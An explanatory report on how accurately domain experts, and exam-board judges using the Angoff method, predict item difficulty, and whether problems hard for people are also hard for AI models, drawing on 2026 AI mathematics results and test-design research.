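# How well domain experts predict which problems AI will solve

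## What does it mean to predict which problems AI will solve?

Specialists often have to judge how hard a problem is. Exam boards use their judgments to set pass marks. In the Angoff method, for instance, experts estimate how borderline candidates would do on each question. Builders of AI tests ask specialists to sort questions by difficulty, and forecasters ask them when a machine will be able to do something it cannot do yet. Specialists base their answers on long experience of what people find hard. That experience may not carry over to machines, so a specialist can know a field thoroughly and still misjudge which of its problems an AI will solve.

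On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results from its AI, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected a proof to require new concepts, but the AI found one by connecting existing ideas. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist whose techniques were used in the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

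*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses from the same week on the blog Proofs and Prompts, contains more such cases. Tim Santens had thought of the quasi-Riemann result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that the AI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems used Sauer's favourite trick, which is borrowed from ergodic theory. Sauer knew the trick very well and was still stunned. Xiaolei Wu recognised nearly all the major open problems of group theory on the list. Wu had expected such a day to come about a year later, and had tried one of the problems many times with ChatGPT, without success.

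These are anecdotes, and people who expected the results had less reason to write in. Henry Wilton, in the same collection, complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. A list of successes leaves out every case in which an expert correctly predicted that AI would fail.

Experts' predictions can fail for different reasons. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so anyone who thought a counterexample unlikely was wrong first about the mathematics and only then about AI. With the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the mistake was about the route to a solution.

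Experts sometimes assess particular methods, and readers can mistake that for a forecast about AI. In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that there was "no pathway for any of these approaches" to reach the hypothesis. Three months later Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it, using a line of work that Alpöge traces to an OpenAI result from October. Maynard's judgement of the earlier methods may well still be correct, but it would have been badly wrong as a forecast about AI.

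### Three kinds of prediction

The most specific kind of prediction is whether a particular model will solve a particular item, meaning a single question, problem or task in a test. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a clean trial of such predictions in *First Proof Second Batch*. They gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published, and had expert referees grade the answers. Each contributor wrote down an estimate of difficulty beforehand. Most estimated the time a person would need, but Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who contributed Problem 8, gave probabilities. They put the chance that a sufficiently advanced system of the day would find the right construction at 60–70%, and the chance that it would verify the construction properly at 40–50%. No system passed on Problem 8. This is only weak evidence against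 their forecast, because an event with a 40–50% chance should fail to happen about half the time, and three of the four systems ran mainly on the same underlying model, so their failures were not independent.

An aggregate prediction is a forecast of the score AI will reach by a given date. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on past questions, made such predictions. They expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Over the two years of the experiment, actual performance was in the far right tail of what forecasters had predicted, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Forecasters can predict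 a model's score without knowing which problems it will get right, because errors on individual problems can cancel out, unless the forecaster consistently underestimates the model.

Some forecasts combine the two by attaching a date to one problem. The forecast for the Riemann hypothesis on Metaculus, a site that pools many people's forecasts, was about 2035 just before the proof appeared, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many forecasters there do not keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. The case is still stronger evidence than most because people had singled out this problem in advance, rather than picking it afterwards from a list of successes.

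Practical predictions are about uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. A model's own score isn't enough to determine uplift, because a failing answer might still save somebody time. One of the AI solutions to First Proof's Problem 10 fell short of a pass, but a referee thought an expert could repair it in two days to a week. The contributors had guessed that a strong graduate student would need two or three weeks to prove the result from scratch. The comparison is rough, since one estimate is for an expert and the other is for a student.

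Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, was surprised that in early 2026 most of the new AI solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, and few from the AI companies' own teams. One of those hobbyists, Liam Price, did not have the training to check the solutions and relied on a friend to find mathematicians who could. A forecast of what the model could do would not have covered who used it or how they got the solutions checked.

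### Why difficulty belongs to a pair

Item difficulty is how often a stated group of test-takers fails an item. For people, it is usually measured by the proportion correct, the share of the group that answers the item correctly, so a higher number means an easier item. An item has no difficulty independent of the group taking it. Long division, for example, is hard for eight-year-olds and trivial for accountants.

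With machines the point is easier to forget, because an AI can be superb at one thing and poor at its neighbour. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared people and language models on Dutch word puzzles, using three human judgements per puzzle. On 43 items all three were wrong, which makes the human proportion correct zero. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of them. The researchers looked through these puzzles by hand and could not pin down a single cause. Yet human and machine difficulty were far from unrelated: a weaker model, Aya Expanse 32B, got 17.8% of the puzzles that all three judgements had missed and 46.8% of those that all three had got right. (Three judgements is a thin sample, and some of the 43 would surely fall to a larger group of people.)

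First Proof has starker reversals between human effort and AI success. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy reported that Problem 6 took four to five months of serious effort, and two AI systems solved it with essentially no flaws. Larry Guth's Problem 4 took about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system solved it. As one would expect, all four systems passed Problem 7, which had taken its authors only hours. Ten problems are too few to give a meaningful correlation, and the set was filtered. The organisers wanted a spread of perceived difficulty, and models with a 30-minute limit had already failed on all ten.

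For an AI, the "group" has to include the conditions as well as the model. Kevin Barreto, the friend who worked with Price on the Erdős problems, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was open, so the pair learned to present problems as easier than they were. The budget matters too. On First Proof's Problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own produced a proof with a serious error, at a cost of $11. Software written by a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, which made many calls to mainly the same model, produced a correct and novel proof for $313. Whether the model could solve Problem 5 therefore depended on the setup, and an expert asked for odds would have needed to know which setup was meant.

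Being good at solving problems does not make someone good at judging how hard they are for others. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) had language models estimate how hard test items were for students. Larger models were not reliably more accurate. They tended to agree with one another and differ from the students' results, apparently because they could not keep their own knowledge from affecting their estimates.

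Test designers express the pairing of solver and item with an item response model, a formula that gives the chance of success from a solver's ability and an item's difficulty. The simplest version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of success depends only on the gap between the solver's ability and the item's difficulty. It is about 12% when ability is 2 units below difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and about 88% when ability is 2 units above. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave these chances unchanged, so difficulty has meaning only in relation to the solvers.

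Suppose an AI has a 12%, 50% and 88% chance of solving three items, and its successor is 2 units more able. The successor's chances are 50%, 88% and 98%. The order of the items is the same, but the old percentages are all too low. An expert who last looked closely at AI a year ago could easily rank the items correctly but underestimate the AI's chance of solving each one.

The formula also makes the strong assumption that a problem is equally difficult for every solver. Problems 4 and 6 seem to conflict with this. If one is harder for people and the other is harder for AI, each problem needs one difficulty for people and another for AI.

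### Order and level

How should we score an expert's predictions? Suppose an expert gives an AI the following chances of solving five problems, and the AI then solves the first four.

| Problem | Forecast | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | solved | 0.01 |
| B | 80% | solved | 0.04 |
| C | 60% | solved | 0.16 |
| D | 40% | solved | 0.36 |
| E | 20% | not solved | 0.04 |

Ranking accuracy is how well a judge orders items from easy to hard, whatever the judge's overall optimism. Here it is perfect, because every problem the AI solved had a higher forecast than the one it failed. (It is also cheap. With a single failure among five, a random ordering would do as well one time in five.)

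Bias is the average forecast minus the share of problems the AI solved. The expert's forecasts average 58% and the AI solved 80%, so the expert was 22 percentage points too pessimistic.

An expert is calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the problems they put at 70% should get solved. Five forecasts at five different probabilities are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated. That takes many forecasts, and experts on research problems seldom make many.

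The Brier score combines order and level into one number. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for solved and 0 for not solved, and lower is better. The squared errors in the table add up to 0.61, so the expert's score over five problems is 0.122. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Someone who knew in advance that the AI would solve 80% of the problems, and forecast 80% for each, would have scored 0.16. The expert did better than that by judging which problems the AI was more likely to solve.

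In the item response model, raising the AI's assumed ability by about 1.4 units while leaving the difficulties unchanged multiplies the expert's odds on every problem by four. The forecasts become roughly 97%, 94%, 86%, 73% and 50%, their average rises to 80%, and the Brier score falls to 0.07. This adjustment uses hindsight, but it shows that underestimating the AI's ability accounts for much of the expert's error. An expert can rank problems well by difficulty and still misjudge how many the AI will solve. That misjudgment is easier to correct than a poor ranking, given a few results from the model in question.

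A single adjustment to the expert's estimate of the AI's ability can't correct forecasts that rank the problems in the wrong order. An expert who gave the same five problems 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% would have no bias, since the forecasts average exactly 80%, but would score 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% for every problem.

A low Brier score can also overstate a forecaster's skill, and scores are comparable only on the same items. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its AI agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Someone who had put the chance at zero for every problem would have scored about 0.025, far better than the expert in the table, with no idea which nine would be resolved.

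### Who relies on these judgements

Benchmark builders depend mostly on ranking problems correctly by how hard they are for AI. The research group Epoch AI sorted the questions in FrontierMath, its test of hard mathematics, into undergraduate, graduate and research tiers, and later added a fourth meant to challenge even academic mathematicians, according to Scientific American. Tiers like these can be useful even if nobody knows what score a given model will get, as long as the higher tiers are harder for AI.

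Forecasters need to predict what level of performance AI will reach and by what date. Knowing the subject doesn't guarantee that they will get either right. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that subject-matter experts are often poor forecasters in their own area.

AI developers and government officials need the most from expert judgement. Some of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Misjudging a model's overall level of ability then leads directly to a wrong decision. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards once its model could solve 70% of a set of dangerous tasks, and had asked the expert in the table. The expert would have ranked the tasks perfectly but put the model at 58%, and so would have wrongly advised that the safeguards could wait.

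## How accurately do specialists judge difficulty for people?

Exam boards, like that developer, have long had to turn judgements about single items into a pass mark. Unlike the developer, they usually find out how good the judgements were, because hundreds or thousands of people then sit the exam. Specialists should also find it easier to judge difficulty for people than for AI, since they were once students of the subject and have often taught it.

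### The Angoff method

A cut score is the score at which a decision changes, such as from fail to pass. The Angoff method is one of the most common ways to set a cut score using expert judgement. It is named after William Angoff, who described it in a 1971 book chapter later reissued as *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (1984). According to Ricker's review of the method, *Setting Cut-Scores* (2006), the version now in use appeared only in a footnote to that chapter.

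Zieky and Perie set out the procedure for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*. The organisers recruit perhaps 10 to 15 judges, who agree on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who knows just enough to pass. Each judge then estimates, for every item, the chance that such a candidate would answer correctly. Judges who dislike probabilities can instead estimate how many of 100 borderline candidates would do so. Where the estimates differ widely, a judge with a high estimate and a judge with a low one explain their reasons, and anyone may revise. The organisers then average the estimates for each item and add up the averages.

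Here is a panel of three judges rating a five-item test.

| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The cut score is 3 out of 5, the score that a borderline candidate would get on average if the judges are right.

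If the experts' estimates are wrong, the arithmetic won't show it. Suppose borderline candidates' chance of success on every item is 0.1 higher than estimated. They would average 3.5, and a cut score of 3 would pass people below the standard the panel had in mind. The method therefore depends on experts being able to estimate difficulty for borderline candidates, who are mostly imaginary and whom few judges have ever met as a group.

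### How close the estimates come

Bejar (1981), in *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics*, gave experts about as much help as anyone could ask for. Four test developers at ETS, with between 3 and 20 years' experience, estimated the difficulty of multiple-choice items on written English. Bejar compared their estimates with results from close to 2,000 students. In three training sessions of three hours each, the developers rated items, discussed them, rated them again and then saw the real figures. The correlation between their pooled estimates and the measured difficulty did not reach .50. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relation.)

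Four more sessions followed, each on particular kinds of grammatical error. The developers then rated 100 items using a table of the average difficulty of each kind of error. Their ratings now agreed very closely, with reliabilities of .95 and .91 on the two halves of the set. Some of that agreement must have come from discussing the items together and reading the same table. But their accuracy still did not approach .80, which Bejar took as the level needed to replace trials with students. Two measurements of the same items on different occasions correlate at roughly that level. The developers also could not say what made one item harder than another that tested the same error.

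Unlike those developers, the 26 sixth-grade teachers in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty* (Impara and Plake, 1998) knew the students. They estimated how their 724 pupils would do on a 50-item science test used across the school district. Their estimates were more accurate for the whole group than for borderline pupils, but not highly accurate for either. This is a problem for the Angoff method, which relies on estimates for borderline test-takers. Ricker reports that Impara and Plake later suggested that the teachers had lacked training and practice. That may partly explain the result, but Bejar's developers had 21 hours of training.

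*A Comparison of Difficulty Indices Predicted by Experts and Calculated Empirically* (Güler, İlhan and Taşdelen Teker, 2021) examined how much experts differ in accuracy. Ten specialists in educational measurement estimated the difficulty of 25 multiple-choice items on their own subject, which 222 trainee teachers at a Turkish university then answered. The correlation between estimated and actual difficulty ranged from .25 for the least accurate expert to .71 for the most accurate. Pooling all ten experts' estimates gave a correlation of .61, higher than that of nine of the ten individuals. The pooled estimates still contained some large errors. Two items had almost the same estimated difficulty, but 78% of the trainees got one right and 21% got the other right.

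Güler and colleagues saw no clear pattern by academic title or teaching experience, but the four experts who had taught the subject had an average correlation of about .52, compared with about .35 for the six who had not. With ten people and 25 items, this difference could easily be chance, and the lecturer who had taught these trainees had a correlation of only .47. The ten also included the people who wrote the test, which should, if anything, have helped.

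Sayin and Gören (2023), in *Comparing Estimated and Real Item Difficulty Using Multi-Facet Rasch Analysis*, compared 12 experts' difficulty estimates with the answers of 1,165 students on a 12-item test modelled on the Turkish teacher certification exam. They used an item response model that also accounts for how strict each judge is. The experts judged moderately difficult items well but tended to underestimate the difficulty of medium-easy ones. The test had only a few items at each level of difficulty, so the study is weak evidence about where experts go wrong.

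Some studies found judges to be much more accurate. Ricker cites a 1999 study by Goodwin in which judges' estimates for borderline candidates differed from the measured values by only 0.03 on average, and a 2001 study by Plake and Impara with a similar result. If overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the 0.03 average, the errors on single items could be quite large. In *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, eight judges rated two 90-question tests taken by 358 students, and their estimates were off by 0.14 per item on average. That figure comes from comparing each judge with an item response model and mainly reflects how consistent the judge was from item to item, so a judge who was uniformly too strict could still do well on it.

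Bramley (2020), in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, takes a correlation of 0.6 as typical of published Angoff studies. Many panels fall below that. Bramley mentions one study with correlations between 0.39 and 0.49, and the ten medical faculty judges in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* reached 0.437.

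### What a correlation leaves out

If experts' difficulty estimates have a correlation of 0.6 with the number of people who get each item right, they reduce the typical prediction error by only a fifth. Even with the estimates rescaled in the best possible way, the typical error is √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 times what it would be from ignoring the experts and predicting the test's average for every item.

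Correlations also depend on the choice of items. Adding a few sums like 3 + 4 to an algebra exam raises the correlation, because any judge will correctly call them easy, but it doesn't make the judge any better at judging algebra items. Benton (2020), in *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, re-examined earlier studies with this in mind. In most of them, the judges had ranked or compared items instead of estimating a number for each. A selection is below. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the percentage correct, roughly how far a typical item lies from the test's average. "Error left" is how far a typical item lies from a prediction based on the judgements. Both are in percentage points.

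| Test | Correlation | Spread | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, high school admission | .84 | 25.1 | 13.7 |
| Reading, year 7 (Angoff method) | .80 | 25.3 | 15.4 |
| SAT mathematics | .79 | 28.2 | 18.9 |
| GCSE biology | .50 | 23.4 | 20.3 |
| Road haulage, multiple choice | .18 | 16.9 | 16.9 |

The SAT judges' estimates correlate far better with actual difficulty than the road haulage judges' do, yet predictions based on them are slightly further out because the SAT items varied more in difficulty. Benton concludes that the real accuracy of such predictions is much more similar across studies than the correlations suggest. This is true of the last column, but it slightly undervalues the SAT judges, who cut the error by a third, while the road haulage judges did not reduce it at all. Neither group's judgements are accurate enough for someone who needs to know an item's difficulty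 to within ten points.

Benton's own data came from six GCSE mathematics papers, which English pupils take at about 16. Each paper had more than 5,000 candidates, and the correlations ran from .26 to .57. About a third of the items were more than 20 percentage points easier or harder than the judgements predicted, and in most cases the judgements were about as informative as the marks of one randomly chosen candidate. So the high correlation for arithmetic in the table does not hold for school mathematics in general.

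A correlation, like a ranking, doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low overall. Adding 0.2 to every estimate leaves the correlation unchanged but raises the cut score on a 50-item test by 10 points. Experts seem to be better at ranking items by difficulty than at estimating how difficult each one is. Brandon, who reviewed the research on modified Angoff methods in 2004, was reasonably confident that judges' estimates put items in much the same order as their measured difficulties, but thought the estimates probably deviated from the actual values too often and too inconsistently. Brandon also found much of the underlying research too weak for firm conclusions.

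Researchers have more often studied how well teachers judge their pupils, and those results are easily mistaken for evidence about how well they judge difficulty. These studies compare teachers' estimates of how much each pupil knows with the pupils' test scores. *Teachers' judgment accuracy* (Kaufmann, 2024) summarises the earlier meta-analyses. One, covering 16 studies, found a median correlation of .66, and a later one, covering 75 studies, found .53. These correlations are not evidence that teachers can rank exam items by difficulty, because a teacher sees each pupil's work week after week but may never have seen a given item before.

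### Where the errors come from

Researchers have measured these errors much more than they have explained them. *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition* (2019), an ETS review, notes that little research has examined what drives the judgements. There are several possible explanations, and the data support some better than others.

Specialists may forget what was hard to learn, which psychologists call the expert blind spot or the curse of expertise. A step that a specialist takes without noticing can stop a beginner, so the specialist expects too many people to succeed. Bramley points to studies from 1953 and 2014 in which judges thought hard items easier than they were and easy items harder than they were. Forgetting can't explain the second error, so it doesn't seem to be the main problem. The Turkish experts who had taught the subject also did no worse than the others, though teaching may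 remind specialists where beginners get stuck. Zieky and Perie, writing as practitioners, warn that judges who can see the correct answers may find the items easier than they are and set the cut score too high. They sensibly suggest having the judges take the test first, but they don't measure the effect.

Together, the two errors bunch the estimates, making them less spread out than the real difficulties. Some bunching is sensible. A judge who can't tell which items are hard does best to guess near the average for all of them, and one with partial knowledge should go part of the way. The effect on the cut score depends on where the estimates bunch. If borderline candidates succeed on five items 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 70% of the time, the cut score should be 4.2. If the judges pull every estimate halfway toward the test's average of 84%, the total is still 4.2. If they pull halfway toward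 50%, as people unsure of a probability might, the estimates become 72.5%, 70%, 67.5%, 65% and 60%, and the cut score falls to 3.35.

According to Bramley, the 2014 study proposed stretching the estimates back out, on the assumption that judges are unbiased at 50%. Bramley finds this assumption plausible but wants evidence for it. Sayin and Gören's result is hard to compare with this pattern because "difficulty" is ambiguous. If their experts thought medium-easy items were easier than they were, that is the opposite of bunching. But if "difficulty" means the proportion of correct answers, underestimating it would be consistent with bunching.

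The best-documented cause of error is the judge's own knowledge. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 items and then give Angoff estimates for them. Judges gave significantly lower estimates for items they had answered incorrectly. Chang, Dziuban and Hynes (1996) had already found the same effect in *Does A Standard Reflect Minimal Competency Of Examinees Or Judge Competency?*, and also found that the standards were more consistent on items the judges had answered correctly. Judges seem to treat their own experience of an item as typical of other people's.

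A lower estimate isn't necessarily a mistake, since many candidates will probably struggle with an item that an expert struggles with. It is a mistake when the difficulty is specific to the expert, for example because the item falls outside their specialty. Clauser and Hambleton (2014) examined the usual rule that every judge must rate every item. Judges may see unfamiliar items as artificially difficult, and the results suggested that the rule can lower pass marks. In *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (2025), one of three professors declined to rate 22 of 112 machine-learning questions because the professor didn't know enough about some of the concepts, although all three were qualified to teach the courses.

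However, in *Content Specificity of Expert Judgments in a Standard-Setting Study* (1994), 26 college teachers rated items from a general education test, and their ratings were much the same whether or not the items came from their own field. One guess that would reconcile these results with the others is that specialty matters little on general education items, which most college teachers can presumably answer, but a great deal on a technical exam.

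Judges may also have different people in mind. *Angoff anchor statements*, a critique of the wording that panels use to describe the borderline candidate, argues that judges who cannot agree on who belongs in that group will disagree about the items partly for that reason. Even switching between what a candidate "would" and "should" be able to do allows different interpretations. Impara and Plake's findings partly fit this explanation, since the teachers judged difficulty less accurately for the borderline group than for the whole group. But they were not very accurate for the whole group either, even though that task did not require them to imagine a borderline candidate.

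### Whether the total can be right when the items are wrong

Defenders of the Angoff method can accept most of this and reply that exam boards use only the total of the estimates, in which errors on single items can cancel. The same can happen in a forecast of an AI's score. Suppose a test has 100 one-mark items and the typical error on each is 0.2 marks. The typical error in the total is 0.2 × √100, or 2 marks, if the errors are independent, but 20 marks if they all go in the same direction.

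Some practical evidence supports this. Carlson and Smith (1995), in *Using Judgmental Estimates of Item Difficulty to Assemble Test Forms*, built versions of a test that should have equal cut scores according to judges' estimates. The results came close to those of equating, the statistical method of putting two tests on one scale. In the medical study, the ten faculty judges and a panel of five language models made identical pass and fail decisions, although neither panel's item estimates were especially accurate. Both panels could still have agreed on a wrong cut score.

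Benton calculated how far judges' errors on individual questions cancel out across the GCSE papers. On one 60-mark paper, independent errors of the usual size would leave a standard error of about 2.5 marks, so a grade boundary could reasonably fall anywhere in a ten-mark range. Benton then split another paper at random into two halves, 100 times over, and checked whether the judges' ratings correctly identified the harder half. They were wrong in 28 of the splits. Some of those halves will have been almost equally difficult, and so hard to rank, but an exam board that relied on the ratings would still have moved its pass mark in the wrong direction each time.

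Bramley reached a similar answer by simulation. With a correlation of 0.6 between estimated and real difficulty, the cut score on a 60-mark test was within one mark of the correct value about half the time, and three or more marks away about a quarter of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, which is much higher than studies usually find, it was within one mark 75% to 80% of the time. Both calculations assume that the judges have no shared bias, and Bramley's also assumes that their estimates don't bunch together. *Insights into the Angoff method*, another simulation study, recommends at least 15 judges for exams of 80 items or more. A second panel of that size would probably set a similar cut score, but if all the judges expect too much of candidates, adding more judges won't correct the error.

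The other defence is that a cut score is a policy choice as well as an estimate. Zieky and Perie hold that there is no "true" cut score that even a perfect panel could discover. Somebody has to decide whether it is worse to pass someone who deserves to fail or to fail someone who deserves to pass. The answer is obvious for airline pilots, but reasonable people disagree about school-leavers. Policymakers may properly raise or lower a panel's figure on these grounds.

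This is right about the standard, but the estimates can still be wrong. A panel is free to decide how much a newly qualified doctor must know, but the share of doctors at that level who would answer item 12 correctly is a matter of fact. Zieky and Perie themselves say that the judgements need a "reality check" against the results of real test-takers. Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009), in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, describe a disagreement in the field about this need. Some regard it as a fatal flaw in a method that is supposed to rely on expert judgement, while others think it appropriate for experts to take the data into account.

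After reviewing 72 reports on how researchers had developed tests, Beck (2020), in *Ensuring content validity of psychological and educational tests*, sets a different limit on what to ask experts. Beck advises test developers not to ask experts for anything the developers can reliably find out themselves. Item difficulty for people fits that description, at least when there is time to try the items out. Exam boards often can't follow this advice, because showing the items to students in advance risks leaking the exam.

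## Are problems that are hard for people also hard for AI?

An exam board can measure how hard each item is for people by trying it out on students. If the same items tend to be hard for AI, the board could use those results to predict which ones a model will get wrong. A specialist who knows what students find hard could do the same, given the model's general level of ability. But if difficulty for people and for AI differs, even a specialist who judges the former perfectly could predict the model's mistakes poorly.

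The items that AI models fail tend to be ones that people find hard, but the best models now solve most of the items that people find hard. Human difficulty is therefore a fair guide to which items an AI is more likely to fail, but a poor one to how many it will fail. Models also still sometimes fail questions that almost anyone can answer, most of which involve pictures.

### The picture in 2024

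Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, examined whether AI models make more errors on questions that people find harder. They tested 32 language models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from an open scientific project. The models added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and did office chores such as rearranging a timetable. The researchers asked every question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers.

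The researchers needed one scale of difficulty for all five tasks, so they recruited people online, mostly non-experts, and asked how likely a person would be to fail various items. For most tasks, they then picked the feature that best matched those expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, and converted it to a score from 0 to 100. For the science questions, they used existing human ratings. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, meaning that people expected about 35% of people to fail. A seven-letter anagram scored 50 and a 16-letter one scored 97. The scale measures how hard people expected the items to be for other people, not for an AI.

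Even so, expected difficulty predicted AI errors quite well. Models got fewer items right as it rose, and the correlation was high in almost every case. But even on the easiest items, models were rarely accurate enough to trust. The main exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on the science questions up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5, mainly on items of medium or high difficulty and did little better on the easy ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fails at "Add 3913 and 92" until the user rewrites it as "3913 + 92 =".

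A model can be unreliable in this way even if its accuracy correlates strongly with difficulty. Suppose we sort items into four bands from easy to hard. One model gets 100%, 100%, 0% and 0% of them right, and another gets 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. Both average 50%, and both do worse on harder items. An expert who knows the bands can predict exactly which items the first model will fail, but can't be sure about any item for the second. Zhou and colleagues call closeness to the first pattern "difficulty concordance". They found less of it in models trained to follow instructions than in the raw versions, although the trained models were right more often.

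These models are old and, unlike later ones, did not work through a problem step by step before answering, so their failure rates on simple sums are out of date.

### Newer models on exams and puzzles

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* had 21 newer models take four exams whose difficulty for students is known, and also rate how hard the questions were. The medical questions come from the United States licensing exam, and more than 300 medical students had tried each one. The researchers treated the models as a class of students, used an item response model to estimate how hard each question was for the models, and compared that with how hard it had been for people.

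| Exam | Correlation between AI and human difficulty | Hardest third for people: share that over 90% of models solved | Easiest third for people: share that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | .13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | .31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | .30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | .39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

All four correlations are low, and lower than most that exam researchers report for human judges. The disagreement is almost entirely in one direction. Many items that students found hard were very easy for the models, but there were almost no items that students found easy and most models failed. This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, who counted any failure on an easy item. The last column includes only items that more than half of the models failed.

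On the medical exam, difficulty for students made hardly any difference. Of the third of questions that students found hardest, 70% were solved by more than 90% of the models, and the overall figures imply about 78% for the rest. The gap was wider on the Cambridge reading test, at 22% against about 42%. The medical correlation was low partly because most questions were easy for the models. Nearly all the models solved three-quarters of them, which left little variation for human difficulty to predict.

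The stronger models gave the items similar difficulty ratings, but these ratings differed from the students' results. A specialist who asks several of these models which items are hard may therefore get the same wrong answer from each.

The Dutch word puzzles show more clearly that problems people find hard can remain harder for models even as the models improve. In each puzzle, three clues point to different senses of one word. *The Shared Word* grouped its 200 test puzzles by how many of the three human judgements were right. The figures below are the percentage of puzzles that each model solved.

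| Model | No person right | One right | Two right | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4 | 50.0 | 68.6 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 46.5 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 95.3 |

Every row rises from left to right, so the puzzles that people found harder were also harder for all four models. The pattern is messier for the weakest models in the study. Even GPT-5.6 Sol at its best was almost six times as likely to fail a puzzle that nobody had solved as one that all three people had solved. But predicting failure on all 43 puzzles in the first column became much less accurate, dropping from about 69% correct for GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025, to 28% for Sol in July 2026.

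### Ratings by textbook authors and quiz writers

When students' results aren't available, people rely on difficulty labels that an author attached to each question. These labels are expert judgements of how hard the questions are for people, so comparing them with AI results directly tests whether such judgements also predict how well AI does.

Bralin and Rebello (2026), in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, took 1,203 problems from Halliday and Resnick's *Fundamentals of Physics*, a standard undergraduate textbook whose authors mark each problem as easy, medium or hard. They gave each problem five times to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Its accuracy fell with rated difficulty, from 94% on easy problems to 88% on medium ones and 84% on hard ones. The odds of a correct answer to a hard problem were about a third of those for an easy one.

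Knowing the difficulty labels would have helped a forecaster only slightly. Someone who knew only o4-mini's overall accuracy and predicted a 90% chance of success on every problem would have had a Brier score of about 0.088. Also knowing each problem's label and the exact success rate for each label would have improved the score to about 0.087. o4-mini solved a smaller share of the problems labeled hard, but it still solved most of them.

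Whether a problem had an image was a more useful predictor than the authors' difficulty labels. The model got 96% of the text-only problems right and 79% of those with an image. A forecaster who checked only for an image would have scored about 0.082. The gap was much larger in some chapters. In the first chapter on waves, accuracy was 93% on text-only problems and 17% on problems with images, though only seven problems there had one. The statistical tests of the labels don't account for images, so if harder problems more often have images, some of the apparent effect of difficulty is due to the images.

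AI models also scored lower on questions that quiz writers had labelled as harder. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 8,640 French quiz questions with four answer options. Average accuracy was 60% on beginner questions, 52% on middle-level questions and 48% on expert questions, compared with 25% for guessing.

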